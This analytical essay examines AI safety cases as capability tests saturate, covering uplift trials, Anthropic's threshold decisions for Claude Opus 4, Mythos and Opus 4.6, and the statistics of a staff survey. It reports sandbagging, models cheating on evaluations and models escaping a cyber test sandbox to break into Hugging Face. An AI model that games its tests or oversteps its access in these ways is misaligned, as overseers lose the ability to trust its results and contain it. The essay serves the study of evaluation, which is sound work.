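# Safety arguments for AI models whose dangerous capabilities can no longer be ruled out

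## What an inability argument claims and how a saturated test breaks it

An inability argument claims that an AI model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing, even if someone tries to make it. For several years, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind relied mainly on this argument to justify releasing their most capable language models to the public. Some of the skills these models use to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer could also help a criminal break into a power company's network, or help a person with little training make a biological weapon. So before each release the companies tested the model on tasks from those fields, and took poor results as a sign that it was safe to release. In 2025 the strongest models began to do well on the tests, and the companies had to find other grounds for releasing them.

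A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can perform, or help a person perform, tasks that lead to severe harm. Developers compare the result with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability set in advance in the developer's own policy that triggers stronger protections when a model reaches it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of testing whether a model can correctly answer more than half of a set of questions about developing bioweapons. To rule out a capability is to conclude from the evidence that the model is below the threshold. A developer who says it "cannot rule out" a capability no longer has grounds for that conclusion, but has not found that the model is above the threshold.

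The protections that a threshold triggers include safeguards, which are any measures that stop or limit harmful use of a capable model. For example, a developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or it can ban the accounts of people who keep making them. An inability argument is that the model would do no serious harm even if it complied with every request, so it doesn't rely on safeguards.

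A test score and a threshold become an argument only when someone explains why the score bears on safety. Engineers in hazardous industries write that explanation down as a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. The practice began formally in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could borrow from it. One difference makes it awkward to apply to AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that conventional engineers build to a precise specification, whereas AI developers discover what a model can do only after they have trained it. Much of an AI safety case therefore concerns whether the developer has correctly identified what the model can do.

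Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments that a developer could put in a safety case into four kinds, and illustrated them with a robber who might steal a diamond:

- An inability argument holds that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, as if the robber were an infant.
- A control argument holds that the system could not cause one given the restrictions around it, as if the robber were in jail.
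- A trustworthiness argument holds that the system could cause one but reliably behaves as its developer intends, as if the robber did not steal.
- A deference argument holds that a credible AI adviser vouches for the system, much as an owner might take a security firm's word that the diamond is safe.

Safeguards against misuse can count as either control or trustworthiness. A filter that blocks dangerous answers restricts the model from outside, while training a model to refuse changes how it behaves. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to work down the list as models improved. They rated dangerous capability evaluations strong on the confidence they could give but weak on scalability, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) contains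 the same forecast about inability and extends it to control, because a control argument also requires that the model not be capable enough to get past its restrictions.

### A worked example: the cyber template

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) gives a full inability argument about computer attacks for a hypothetical model. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues wrote it at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the British government's AI Safety Institute. They break a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each one directly. They also record defeaters, which are reasons that, if true, would break a step in the argument.

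The top claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues divide this into a claim about conventional attacks, which use techniques that defenders already see and understand, and a claim about novel ones. The developer can't test for a kind of attack nobody has thought of, so for novel attacks it has to monitor how people use the model, promise to revise the safety case if something new appears, and keep a procedure ready for taking the model offline. Goemans and colleagues list two defeaters here. Harm could arrive faster than the people monitoring can react, and a company has strong incentives not to withdraw a product. This part of the template is hardly an inability argument, and it works poorly for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer cannot take them back.

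For conventional attacks, the developer draws up risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", perhaps a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks, who wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure such as the water supply. The developer claims that the model gives this person no uplift. Uplift generally means how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with other available tools. Goemans and colleagues use a coarser measure, in which uplift occurs when the model raises an attacker to a higher tier, here a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years of professional experience. The developer concentrates on the easiest harmful scenarios, reasoning that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

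Testers cannot have a model attack a real water company, so they use proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that should track the real ability. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, a standard hacking exercise in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a target system. One set covers finding weaknesses and another covers exploiting them. To know what score matters, the testers need a baseline, ideally from an experiment in which non-experts and apprentices attempt the same challenges with only internet search to help them. Then they run the model, either by itself or with a person prompting and correcting it, or they give it to human volunteers and score the volunteers. People can then check the claim at the bottom of the argument, that the model did not score above the apprentice baseline on the challenges about finding weaknesses. The evidence is the score and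 an independent review of how the testers obtained it.

Inferring the top claim from that score requires four premises. One is that the threat model is complete, meaning that it omits no easier route to harm. Goemans and colleagues concede that governments keep some methods of attack secret, and suggest that developers consult national cybersecurity authorities. Another premise is that the proxy tasks represent the real ones. The reason to doubt this premise is partly commercial, since a company that wants to release its model has an incentive to choose tasks the model fails.

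The argument also assumes that the testers drew out the model's full ability. They may have tried too little, since a thorough attempt involves many rounds of rewriting prompts, giving the model tools and fine-tuning it (training it further on worked examples of the task). The model might also hold back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought that the models of the day were very unlikely to be able to do this, but that judgement is now somewhat less secure. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour to suit, according to AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation non-profit METR, raised a similar concern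 in Axios's *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) and added that models increasingly cheat on their evaluations. Neither source describes a model concealing knowledge of weapons, but a tester who relies on a low score now has to address that possibility.

Finally, the argument holds only if later tools add little to what the model can do. People keep improving scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it run programs, check its work and try again. A better scaffold can make an old model more capable without changing the model. Goemans and colleagues recommend watching public leaderboards for such gains and setting the threshold low enough to allow for them.

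In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro about scheming, the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend. Its top claim was that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) objected that this claim was much broader than the evidence for it. They also criticized the case for counting the model as safe if it lacked either stealth or awareness of its own situation, and for attaching test results to claims without arguing why the results supported them.

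### Whether a test can set an upper limit

Better tests might repair some of these weaknesses, but in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) doubt that any amount of testing would repair them all. Completing a task shows that a model can do at least that much, which is a lower bound on its ability, but failing shows only that one combination of prompts and tools did not work. Barnett and Thiergart see no principled way to tell whether a better combination exists, so they conclude that evaluations cannot establish the upper bounds that an inability argument needs.

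Their best example comes from the CyberSecEval 2 test. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the test's buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common type of flaw in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for it. With a new scaffold built by a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and all of them when it could try several times. A developer who had based an inability argument on the 5% result would have been badly wrong, even though the model hadn't changed. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of the literature on safety evaluations, likewise concludes that benchmarks often fail to establish true upper bounds on what a model can do.

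Taken literally, that conclusion seems too strong, because a failed test can be good evidence about a model's upper limit if the model fails badly enough. GPT-2, a model from 2019, struggled to stay on topic when people tried it, which is why nobody fears a catastrophe from it. Clymer and colleagues also use GPT-2 as an example, and attribute this confidence to a margin of safety, meaning that the model fails even at far easier versions of the dangerous task, so no plausible improvement in tools would enable it to do the real one. The Naptime result shows how wide that margin has to be. If a scaffold can take a model from 5% to 71%, a model that falls just short of a threshold has almost no margin, and by 2025 the strongest models were falling just short of thresholds or reaching them.

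Barnett and Thiergart also make a partial exception for misuse. Testers concerned about human attackers need only draw out more of the model's capabilities than the attackers could, not all of them. Testers have some advantages, since they can use a version of the model without safety training and fine-tune it for the dangerous task. These advantages may be enough against amateurs but are much less reassuring against a state, and they mostly disappear if attackers obtain the model's parameters, through theft or because the developer has published them. In any case, Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of their time were missing important threats.

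### What a high score changes

High scores raise a different problem. A test is saturated when models score so high on it that it no longer separates safe from dangerous ability, and scores have risen quickly. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer by searching the web, appeared in 2023, and models matched human performance on it within a year. LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology, appeared in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its questions about correcting errors in laboratory instructions, compared with roughly 79% for human experts with internet access. *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, a February 2025 article in Transformer, reports these figures and adds that OpenAI was using both tests to judge biological capability, and Anthropic was using GPQA.

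It is tempting to read saturation as the mirror image of the earlier situation, so that if a low score meant safe, a high score must mean dangerous. That does not follow, and a little probability explains why. The force of a piece of evidence depends on how much more likely it is under one hypothesis than under the other, a quantity known as the likelihood ratio. Take some invented numbers for a biology test that most new models now pass:

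| Result (all numbers invented) | Chance if the model lacks the dangerous ability | Chance if the model has it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score below the line | 18% | 2% | 9 to 1 for "lacks the ability" |
| Score above the line | 82% | 98% | about 1.2 to 1 for "has the ability" |

Someone who starts out 50% confident that the model lacks the ability would become 90% confident after a low score. After a high score, their confidence would fall only to about 46%. A high score shows that the model knows a lot of biology, but so do other recent models, including harmless ones.

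Both low and high scores on the test may once have been informative. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90% of models without the ability used to fail and 90% of those with it used to pass. A low score would then have favoured "lacks the ability" by 9 to 1, as in the table, and a high score would have favoured "has the ability" by the same ratio. Then ordinary models learned enough textbook science to pass, and a high score became almost no evidence that a model has the ability. A low score would still be as strong evidence as before that a model lacks it, but new models hardly ever score low.

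The four premises of the inability argument concern the top row, since each is a reason to think that a model with the dangerous ability would rarely score low. If poor prompting or sandbagging caused 9% of such models to fall below the line instead of 2%, the ratio for a low score would drop from 9:1 to 2:1. Barrett and colleagues used this kind of comparison to weigh DeepMind's test results, but declined to publish figures because the estimates would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. They judged that the results gave moderate support to the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly at the tasks DeepMind had designed, and only weak support to the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in actual use.

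Experiments with people suggest that a model's high test score can be only loosely connected to real harm. Carter Musheno, writing in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), proposes that a skill becomes a dangerous capability when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". In biology, many of the constraints are physical. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models weaken them. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All had the internet, and half also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers picked the models for their performance on biology benchmarks, and the models ran without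 classifiers, the separate programs that block dangerous exchanges. Four of the 77 people with models finished the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

So models that outscored experts on written tests gave beginners no detectable help in finishing the work. But the trial can't serve as a new inability argument, because so few people finished in either group that only a large effect would have shown up. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, their best estimate was that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further through the individual steps. Stronger models have been released since the trial.

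*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) looked only at work that a person can do on a computer. Across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone. The models by themselves often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices weren't using all of the models' ability. A developer whose model has passed a written biology test can't tell from that result whether the model mostly helps people answer questions or would take a determined person a good part of the way to a weapon.

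### The forecast of February 2025

Some researchers expected the argument to fail. Chan, then at METR, told Transformer that companies were implicitly relying on low benchmark scores to justify safety. In the same article, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which develops ways to contain AI systems that may be working against their operators, predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Chan expected developers to start arguing that their countermeasures would stop a capable model from doing harm, and thought the field was "not at all" ready to test such claims.

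For biological weapons, the forecast came true within months. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections after an uplift trial and other tests could not rule out the capability. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the review that Bengio chairs, reports that major developers also released models with heightened safeguards that year because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Tests for automated AI research remained useful a little longer, until Anthropic turned to a survey of its own staff for Claude Opus 4.6.

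Shlegeris's prediction was right if it means that developers would lose the evidence that their models were incapable, and that loss is enough to defeat an inability argument. If it means that models would actually be able to do the dangerous things, the trials leave it unsettled for biology. There is much less doubt about computer attacks. According to Musheno, OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, that models undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation had exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation.

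## Claude Opus 4: a release after tests could not exclude help with biological weapons

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 before it had determined whether the model had passed its threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction. It had released all its earlier models under AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), the baseline in its Responsible Scaling Policy. At that level Anthropic trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and protects its parameters from opportunistic thieves. Opus 4 was the first model released with ASL-3 protections, which added classifiers for biological weapons, payments to people who found ways past them, and security against theft by sophisticated non-government groups.

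A model reaches the ASL-3 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under its policy, Anthropic must apply the stronger protections to any model that it has not yet shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold, so if an inability argument fails, the model needs more safeguards.

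Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to put enhanced protections on its next leading model whether or not tests had shown a need for them. It wanted the protections ready in time, and it expected the first version to need fixing. It also said it was still evaluating Opus 4 and might return the model to ASL-2.

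### The planning trial

The evidence closest to the threshold came from an uplift trial. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven developers and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic.

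The control group scored 25% ± 13% on average. People with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic released at the same time, scored 42% ± 11%, and people with Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%. Anthropic reported these results as 1.70 and 2.53 times the control score. Every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic had set an uplift of 2.8 times or less as the level that would keep risk acceptable, and 5 times or more (or a raw uplift of 0.8) as the level that would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to 2.8 to rule the capability out.

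That was a reasonable reading of a small trial, which could not distinguish 2.53 from 2.8. If ±13% is the uncertainty in each average, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 6.3. If it is the spread among individual participants, with about nine people in a group, a rough 95% range is still 1.75 to 3.6. No model could have reached the upper line of 5, because the control group averaged 25% and even a perfect plan would have scored only four times as high.

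Anthropic's other tests gave a mixed picture:

| Test | Result that would rule the capability out | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | 2.8 times the control score or less | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Long virology task 2 | Below 0.50 | 0.635 | 0.72 |
| Questions on biological weapons | Fewer than 27 of 33 at expert level | 17 | 17 |

On another test, of troubleshooting virology experiments, even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the expert average of 22.1%, and Anthropic declared the test saturated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that most of the public multiple-choice tests on biological risk had saturated quickly. Anthropic seems to have given the most weight to the opinions of people who had used Opus 4. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the model over three days and judged that it substantially increased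 risk at some steps toward a weapon, although it still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried.

Anthropic's decision on Sonnet 4 is harder to defend. The model scored above the rule-out line on both virology tasks, but Anthropic kept it under ASL-2, reasoning that it was still below 0.80, the much higher line at which the company would have concluded that the capability was present. Anthropic therefore overrode a favourable result for Opus 4 and an unfavourable one for Sonnet 4. Treating the models differently may well have been right, since the gap between them was consistent across most of the evidence. But Anthropic reached its decision by weighing all the evidence together, so an outsider could not have predicted it from the published lines alone.

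OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT Agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as having reached the "High" biological threshold in its policy and switched on the matching safeguards, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

### From written plans to laboratory work

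Sceptics doubted that written tests could measure the skills that matter most in making a biological weapon. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, such as recognizing by eye when cells are unhealthy, which people usually learn from a teacher at the bench. A model could greatly improve someone's plan without supplying that knowledge. Anthropic accepted that written trials were much weaker evidence than real attempts would be, and it had already tried a laboratory version. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people carried out basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no visible difference, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without it. If novices can manage the bench work anyway, the need for tacit knowledge is a weaker safeguard than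 the sceptics suppose.

The 153-person trial by Hong and colleagues was a much stronger test. In it, models gave novices no detectable help in finishing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus of a kind common in gene therapy. Participants came to a laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them, and the researchers had registered their main measure in advance.

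Hong and colleagues planned their study assuming that about 19% of people would succeed without models and 40% with them, but far fewer did. At the observed rates, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (P = 0.059, just short of the usual standard for significance), and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. DNA assembly went worse, because the models often proposed wrong sequences and materials and novices could not notice the errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, which fits the sceptics' view that people learn this work by watching it.

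The pooled estimate was that participants with models succeeded about 1.4 times as often, with an 85.5% probability that the models helped at all. The top of the estimate's range, 2.62, is below Anthropic's 2.8, but the two figures measure different things, so the gap doesn't show that Anthropic was too cautious. Anthropic's figure is a ratio of marks for a written plan, while Hong and colleagues' is a ratio of success rates at the bench. Hong and colleagues also supplied the laboratory and materials, whereas Anthropic's participants had to plan how to obtain such things. The study may also have understated how much the models can help, because participants had four hours of training in using them and 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture of their work. However, participants who used the models more heavily did no better at cell culture.

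A co-author, writing for METR (2026), reported that the trial surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had predicted its outcome, and that several lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat. Forecasters can only guess how much a larger effect would matter. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they thought the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high if a future trial showed a fivefold uplift.

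The trial's results appeared nine months after Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, too late to inform that release. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers launched four new frontier models during it. A company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR therefore recommended running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests, and building safeguards before any trial shows that they are needed. This approach only works if the developer can tighten the safeguards later. The laboratory evidence is a good reason to think mid-2025 models were less dangerous than the written tests implied, but it would have been a poor reason for such a company to delay safeguards.

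### The inability argument at a higher threshold

Anthropic gave up one inability argument for Opus 4 but kept another, saying in the same system card (the technical report that accompanies a new model) that it could confidently rule out ASL-4. That is the level for models that substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Opus 4 did about as well as Sonnet 3.7 on questions about creative biological engineering, and all the models fell clearly short on four of six computational biology tasks. A single biosecurity expert spent two days with the model and thought it unlikely to help other experts much.

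The policy now has two thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons. CB-1, essentially the old ASL-3 threshold, covers helping people with basic training make known weapons. CB-2 covers novel weapons. Anthropic has largely stopped arguing that Claude Mythos 5.1, which it offers only to vetted users, falls below CB-1. In the summary of its *System Card* (2026), dated September 1, Anthropic judges that the model has CB-1 capabilities, but in the detailed section it calls this difficult to say with full confidence. The discrepancy makes little practical difference because Anthropic applies the same protections either way.

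Anthropic now applies the inability argument to the CB-2 threshold. A model crosses it if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whose absence is the main barrier to developing novel weapons. With such a model, a well-resourced team could design, test and deploy a weapon that would otherwise require recruiting one of a handful of world-leading specialists. Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 does not cross this threshold.

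The automated tests alone do not support that conclusion. In one, the model received a set of RNA sequences with measured scores and had to predict the scores of others and design better ones. Its predictions beat the 90th percentile of 57 skilled human participants, and one of its eight attempts beat the best participant. In another, the model had to predict which altered virus shells would assemble correctly, and using its general knowledge it outperformed a program trained specifically on proteins. Anthropic considers such skills necessary but not sufficient for designing novel weapons.

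It relied instead on what people found when they used the model. Experts in biology and chemistry worked through catastrophic scenarios with it and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant insight comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. The experts and other testers said the model recombined published ideas but seldom produced new ones, went along with a user's bad framing, sometimes misreported a paper's conclusions, and offered overconfident plans with errors that only a specialist would catch. These are sensible reasons to doubt that it could replace a specialist, since a team without one wouldn't notice the errors.

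By contrast, one exercise suggests that AI can come close to substituting for specialist expertise. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to devise a way to protect crops from an engineered fungus. The biologists on two teams specialised in plant disease, and those on the other three were general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The group that ran the exercise concluded that the generalists had largely closed the gap in expertise, and Anthropic agreed. However, the specialists were not world leaders, and nobody had to make a plan work in a laboratory.

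Outside reviewers of the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably does not cross CB-2, but objected that the finding depends on the subjective judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts. Of the three in chemistry, two thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0, so a different choice of experts could have noticeably changed the result. The reviewers also suspected that the RNA test understated the model's ability, because Anthropic allowed it only about $50 of computation per attempt. They wanted an independent body to check the chemical and biological evidence, as METR had done for automated AI research.

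Another weakness is that most of the experts used an earlier version of the model, which had not been trained to refuse and may have had somewhat worse failings than the final version. Anthropic acknowledges that this modestly lowers its confidence. A controlled trial would be better evidence, but the METR author expects trials with expert teams to be substantially harder to run than trials with novices, because experts are hard to recruit and success at novel research is hard to define.

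### Changing the threshold as models approach it

Anthropic's conclusion also depends on how it words the threshold, and that wording has changed. Early in 2026, the test for CB-2 was whether a model could "significantly help" capable groups make novel weapons. By June, when it released Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic was asking whether the model could substitute for human expertise, as DeepLearning.AI reported in *Behold Mythos!* The table shows how Anthropic described its upper threshold at three points.

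| Source | Who would benefit | What the model would have to do | Anthropic's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | State programmes with moderate resources | Give substantial uplift, for example by designing novel weapons or speeding up existing work | Opus 4 is well below |
| Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), February | Groups with moderate resources, including teams with experts | Help produce novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Opus 4.6 could not yet provide uplift |
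| Anthropic, September 2026 | A well-resourced team | Functionally substitute for a world-leading specialist | Mythos 5.1 does not cross |

There is a good case for the new wording. The old phrase, "significantly help", sets no clear limit, and any model that is useful to biologists will eventually help a weapons team significantly, as search engines and laboratory software already do. A threshold that every good research tool crosses, like a saturated test, cannot distinguish more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. Under the new wording, the test is whether the model removes a particular obstacle, the shortage of top experts. The change is not purely a relaxation, since Anthropic no longer requires damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The company had also warned in May 2025 that its thinking about this threshold was preliminary and might change.

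The objection is mainly about timing. A developer sets a threshold in advance so that it cannot move it once it has a finished model and a commercial reason to release it. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic called its CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". These statements are compatible with a pass under the new test, but under the earlier one they sound very like an admission that the model had crossed the threshold, or at least that Anthropic could no longer rule this out.

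The substitution test also leaves out some of the danger. A model that let a team's own capable specialist work three times as fast could bring a novel weapon much nearer without substituting for anyone. The 2025 wording explicitly covered this case by counting substantial acceleration of existing work.

Anthropic still took precautions under the new wording. It restricted biology research more widely on Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 than on its weaker models, even though it had found both Mythos models to be below CB-2. It had also applied protections to Opus 4 that a literal reading of the planning trial did not require. The change in wording mostly hurts outsiders, who can no longer compare one finding with the next. Anthropic could have avoided most of this problem by judging each new model against both wordings for a time and publishing both results.

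## Claude Opus 4.6: staff judgement in place of saturated tests of AI research ability

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 after concluding that the model could not replace one of the company's junior researchers. A model that was able to do so might help build its successors. Anthropic worries that AI progress would then become too fast for its present methods of assessing risk, and that whoever got ahead could gain sudden military and political power. The developer's own use of the model could create this danger, even if no outsider misused a released version.

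A model crosses Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold if it can take over the whole job of a junior, remote Anthropic researcher. Anthropic takes this to require working well for weeks on loosely defined problems, not just finishing short tasks. It had built two sets of automated tests to show that a model fell below this level.

The first set tests whether the model can improve machine-learning code. In one task, making low-level code run faster, Anthropic had set the threshold at a 100-fold speedup and estimated that a 300-fold speedup would take a human expert about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold with the usual tools and 427-fold with an experimental scaffold. It still missed the threshold on the hardest forecasting problem and on the complex part of a compiler task, where it passed 65.8% of the checks and needed 90%. Anthropic judged the set saturated or close to it, and stopped using it.

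The second set includes scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers had worked on. A score below 0.6 would rule out that a model had reached the threshold, and a higher one would call for closer scrutiny. Opus 4.6 scored 0.612, or 0.613 in the Risk Report that Anthropic published the same month. Opus 4.5 had already scored 0.604. The designer of the tests chose 0.6 by judgement, so a score a hundredth above it is very weak evidence that a model could do a research job, but Anthropic could no longer use the score to rule that out.

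### The staff survey

Anthropic then based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. It asked them whether there was a more than 50% chance that better scaffolding and tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Earlier surveys had focused on the models' heaviest users, whose work may be unusually easy to automate, so this time Anthropic included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. It acknowledged that people who use a model less are less able to judge it.

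Asking staff is useful because they know what the job involves, including the parts that are hard to turn into a test with a clear right answer. Respondents said that Opus 4.6 lacked taste, lost track of context in large codebases, struggled to revise its plans and could not manage a week of ambiguous work by itself. Some had also seen it take less than a day, with some guidance, to finish a task that would take a junior researcher a week. Respondents' estimates of their own productivity gains from the model ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

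In its summary, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model could become such a replacement. Initially, eleven had said it was unlikely, three that it was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the five who had said it was likely or already possible to clarify their views, and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

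Anthropic's reason for checking the answers was that several of the five people had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with a yes. Some, for example, thought the model unlikely to handle week-long tasks even with human help, or said it barely sped up their own work. Such inconsistencies are a good reason to check an answer, but Anthropic checked all five people's answers when only several had this problem.

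Checking only the people who said yes can lower the count but not raise it. Suppose four of the 16 think the threshold is met, but two of them misread the question and answer no, while two of the other 12 misread it and answer yes. The first count is four, which is correct only because the mistakes cancel out. If the company then interviews everyone who said yes, it finds two mistakes and lowers the count to two, which is wrong even though both corrections were accurate. Anthropic could have avoided this by questioning everyone whose answers looked inconsistent, or by also interviewing some of the eleven who had not said yes.

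The final count of zero was not quite accurate either, because one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR, which reviewed Anthropic's argument, learned this from the company, which explained that the person "was clearly answering something different". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that after the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct its report.

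Anthropic could have reported five yes answers out of 16, explained why it discounted some of them, and still argued that the model fell short of the threshold. It had set no pass mark in advance, and it wrote that it would expect a model over the threshold to get many yes answers across most or all of its internal domains.

### What zero out of sixteen can establish

Even a clean zero from 16 people leaves a lot of room. If a share *p* of all the staff would say yes, the chance that 16 people picked at random all say no is (1 − *p*)^16. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/16), or about 0.17. So a unanimous no is good evidence that fewer than about one in six of the staff would say yes, but it can't show that hardly any would. The same exact binomial method gives much looser limits for the other ways of counting:

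| How the answers are counted | Yes answers out of 16 | Upper limit on the share of staff who would say yes (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| After follow-up, as Anthropic reported them | 0 | 17% |
| With the person who never directly answered as a yes | 1 | 26% |
| First answers | 5 | 55% |

Anthropic would have needed 299 respondents, all answering no, to lower the limit to 1%. The calculation also assumes a random sample, but Anthropic chose its respondents deliberately.

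A larger problem is that the limit applies to what staff believe, not to what the model can do. Surveying more people with the same form wouldn't fix this, because the most sceptical answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a junior colleague, all 16 would have chosen that answer. The result would still have been zero out of 16, even though a 40% chance is too high to rule the capability out.

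The 16 answers also cannot be counted as 16 independent trials of the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement, and that each person had a 30% chance of wrongly saying no. If their mistakes were independent, the chance of all 16 being wrong would be about four in a billion. But colleagues use the same tools and hear about the same successes and failures, so they may make the same mistake. If there were a 10% chance that none of them knew about a scaffold that would make this possible, the chance of a unanimous wrong answer would be at least 10%, however many people Anthropic asked.

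That possibility is plausible. The experimental scaffold in the coding task had more than doubled the model's best speedup, and Anthropic took this as a sign that current tools might be holding the model back. It described the model as in a "gray zone" and said the case for ruling out the threshold was more tenuous than for any earlier model. The same difficulty arises wherever a few people's opinions replace a test, as in Anthropic's CB-2 finding for Mythos 5.1, which relied on a handful of experts.

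I would put more weight on the failures that staff observed than on their votes.

The threshold requires full automation, so the model falls short if it reliably fails at even one kind of ordinary research work. Anthropic reviewed how its staff used Opus 4.6 for coding and found a significant number of real tasks that the model failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. This evidence would have been more persuasive if Anthropic had published the tasks, how often the model failed them and how hard anyone had tried to get it to succeed.

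### METR's review

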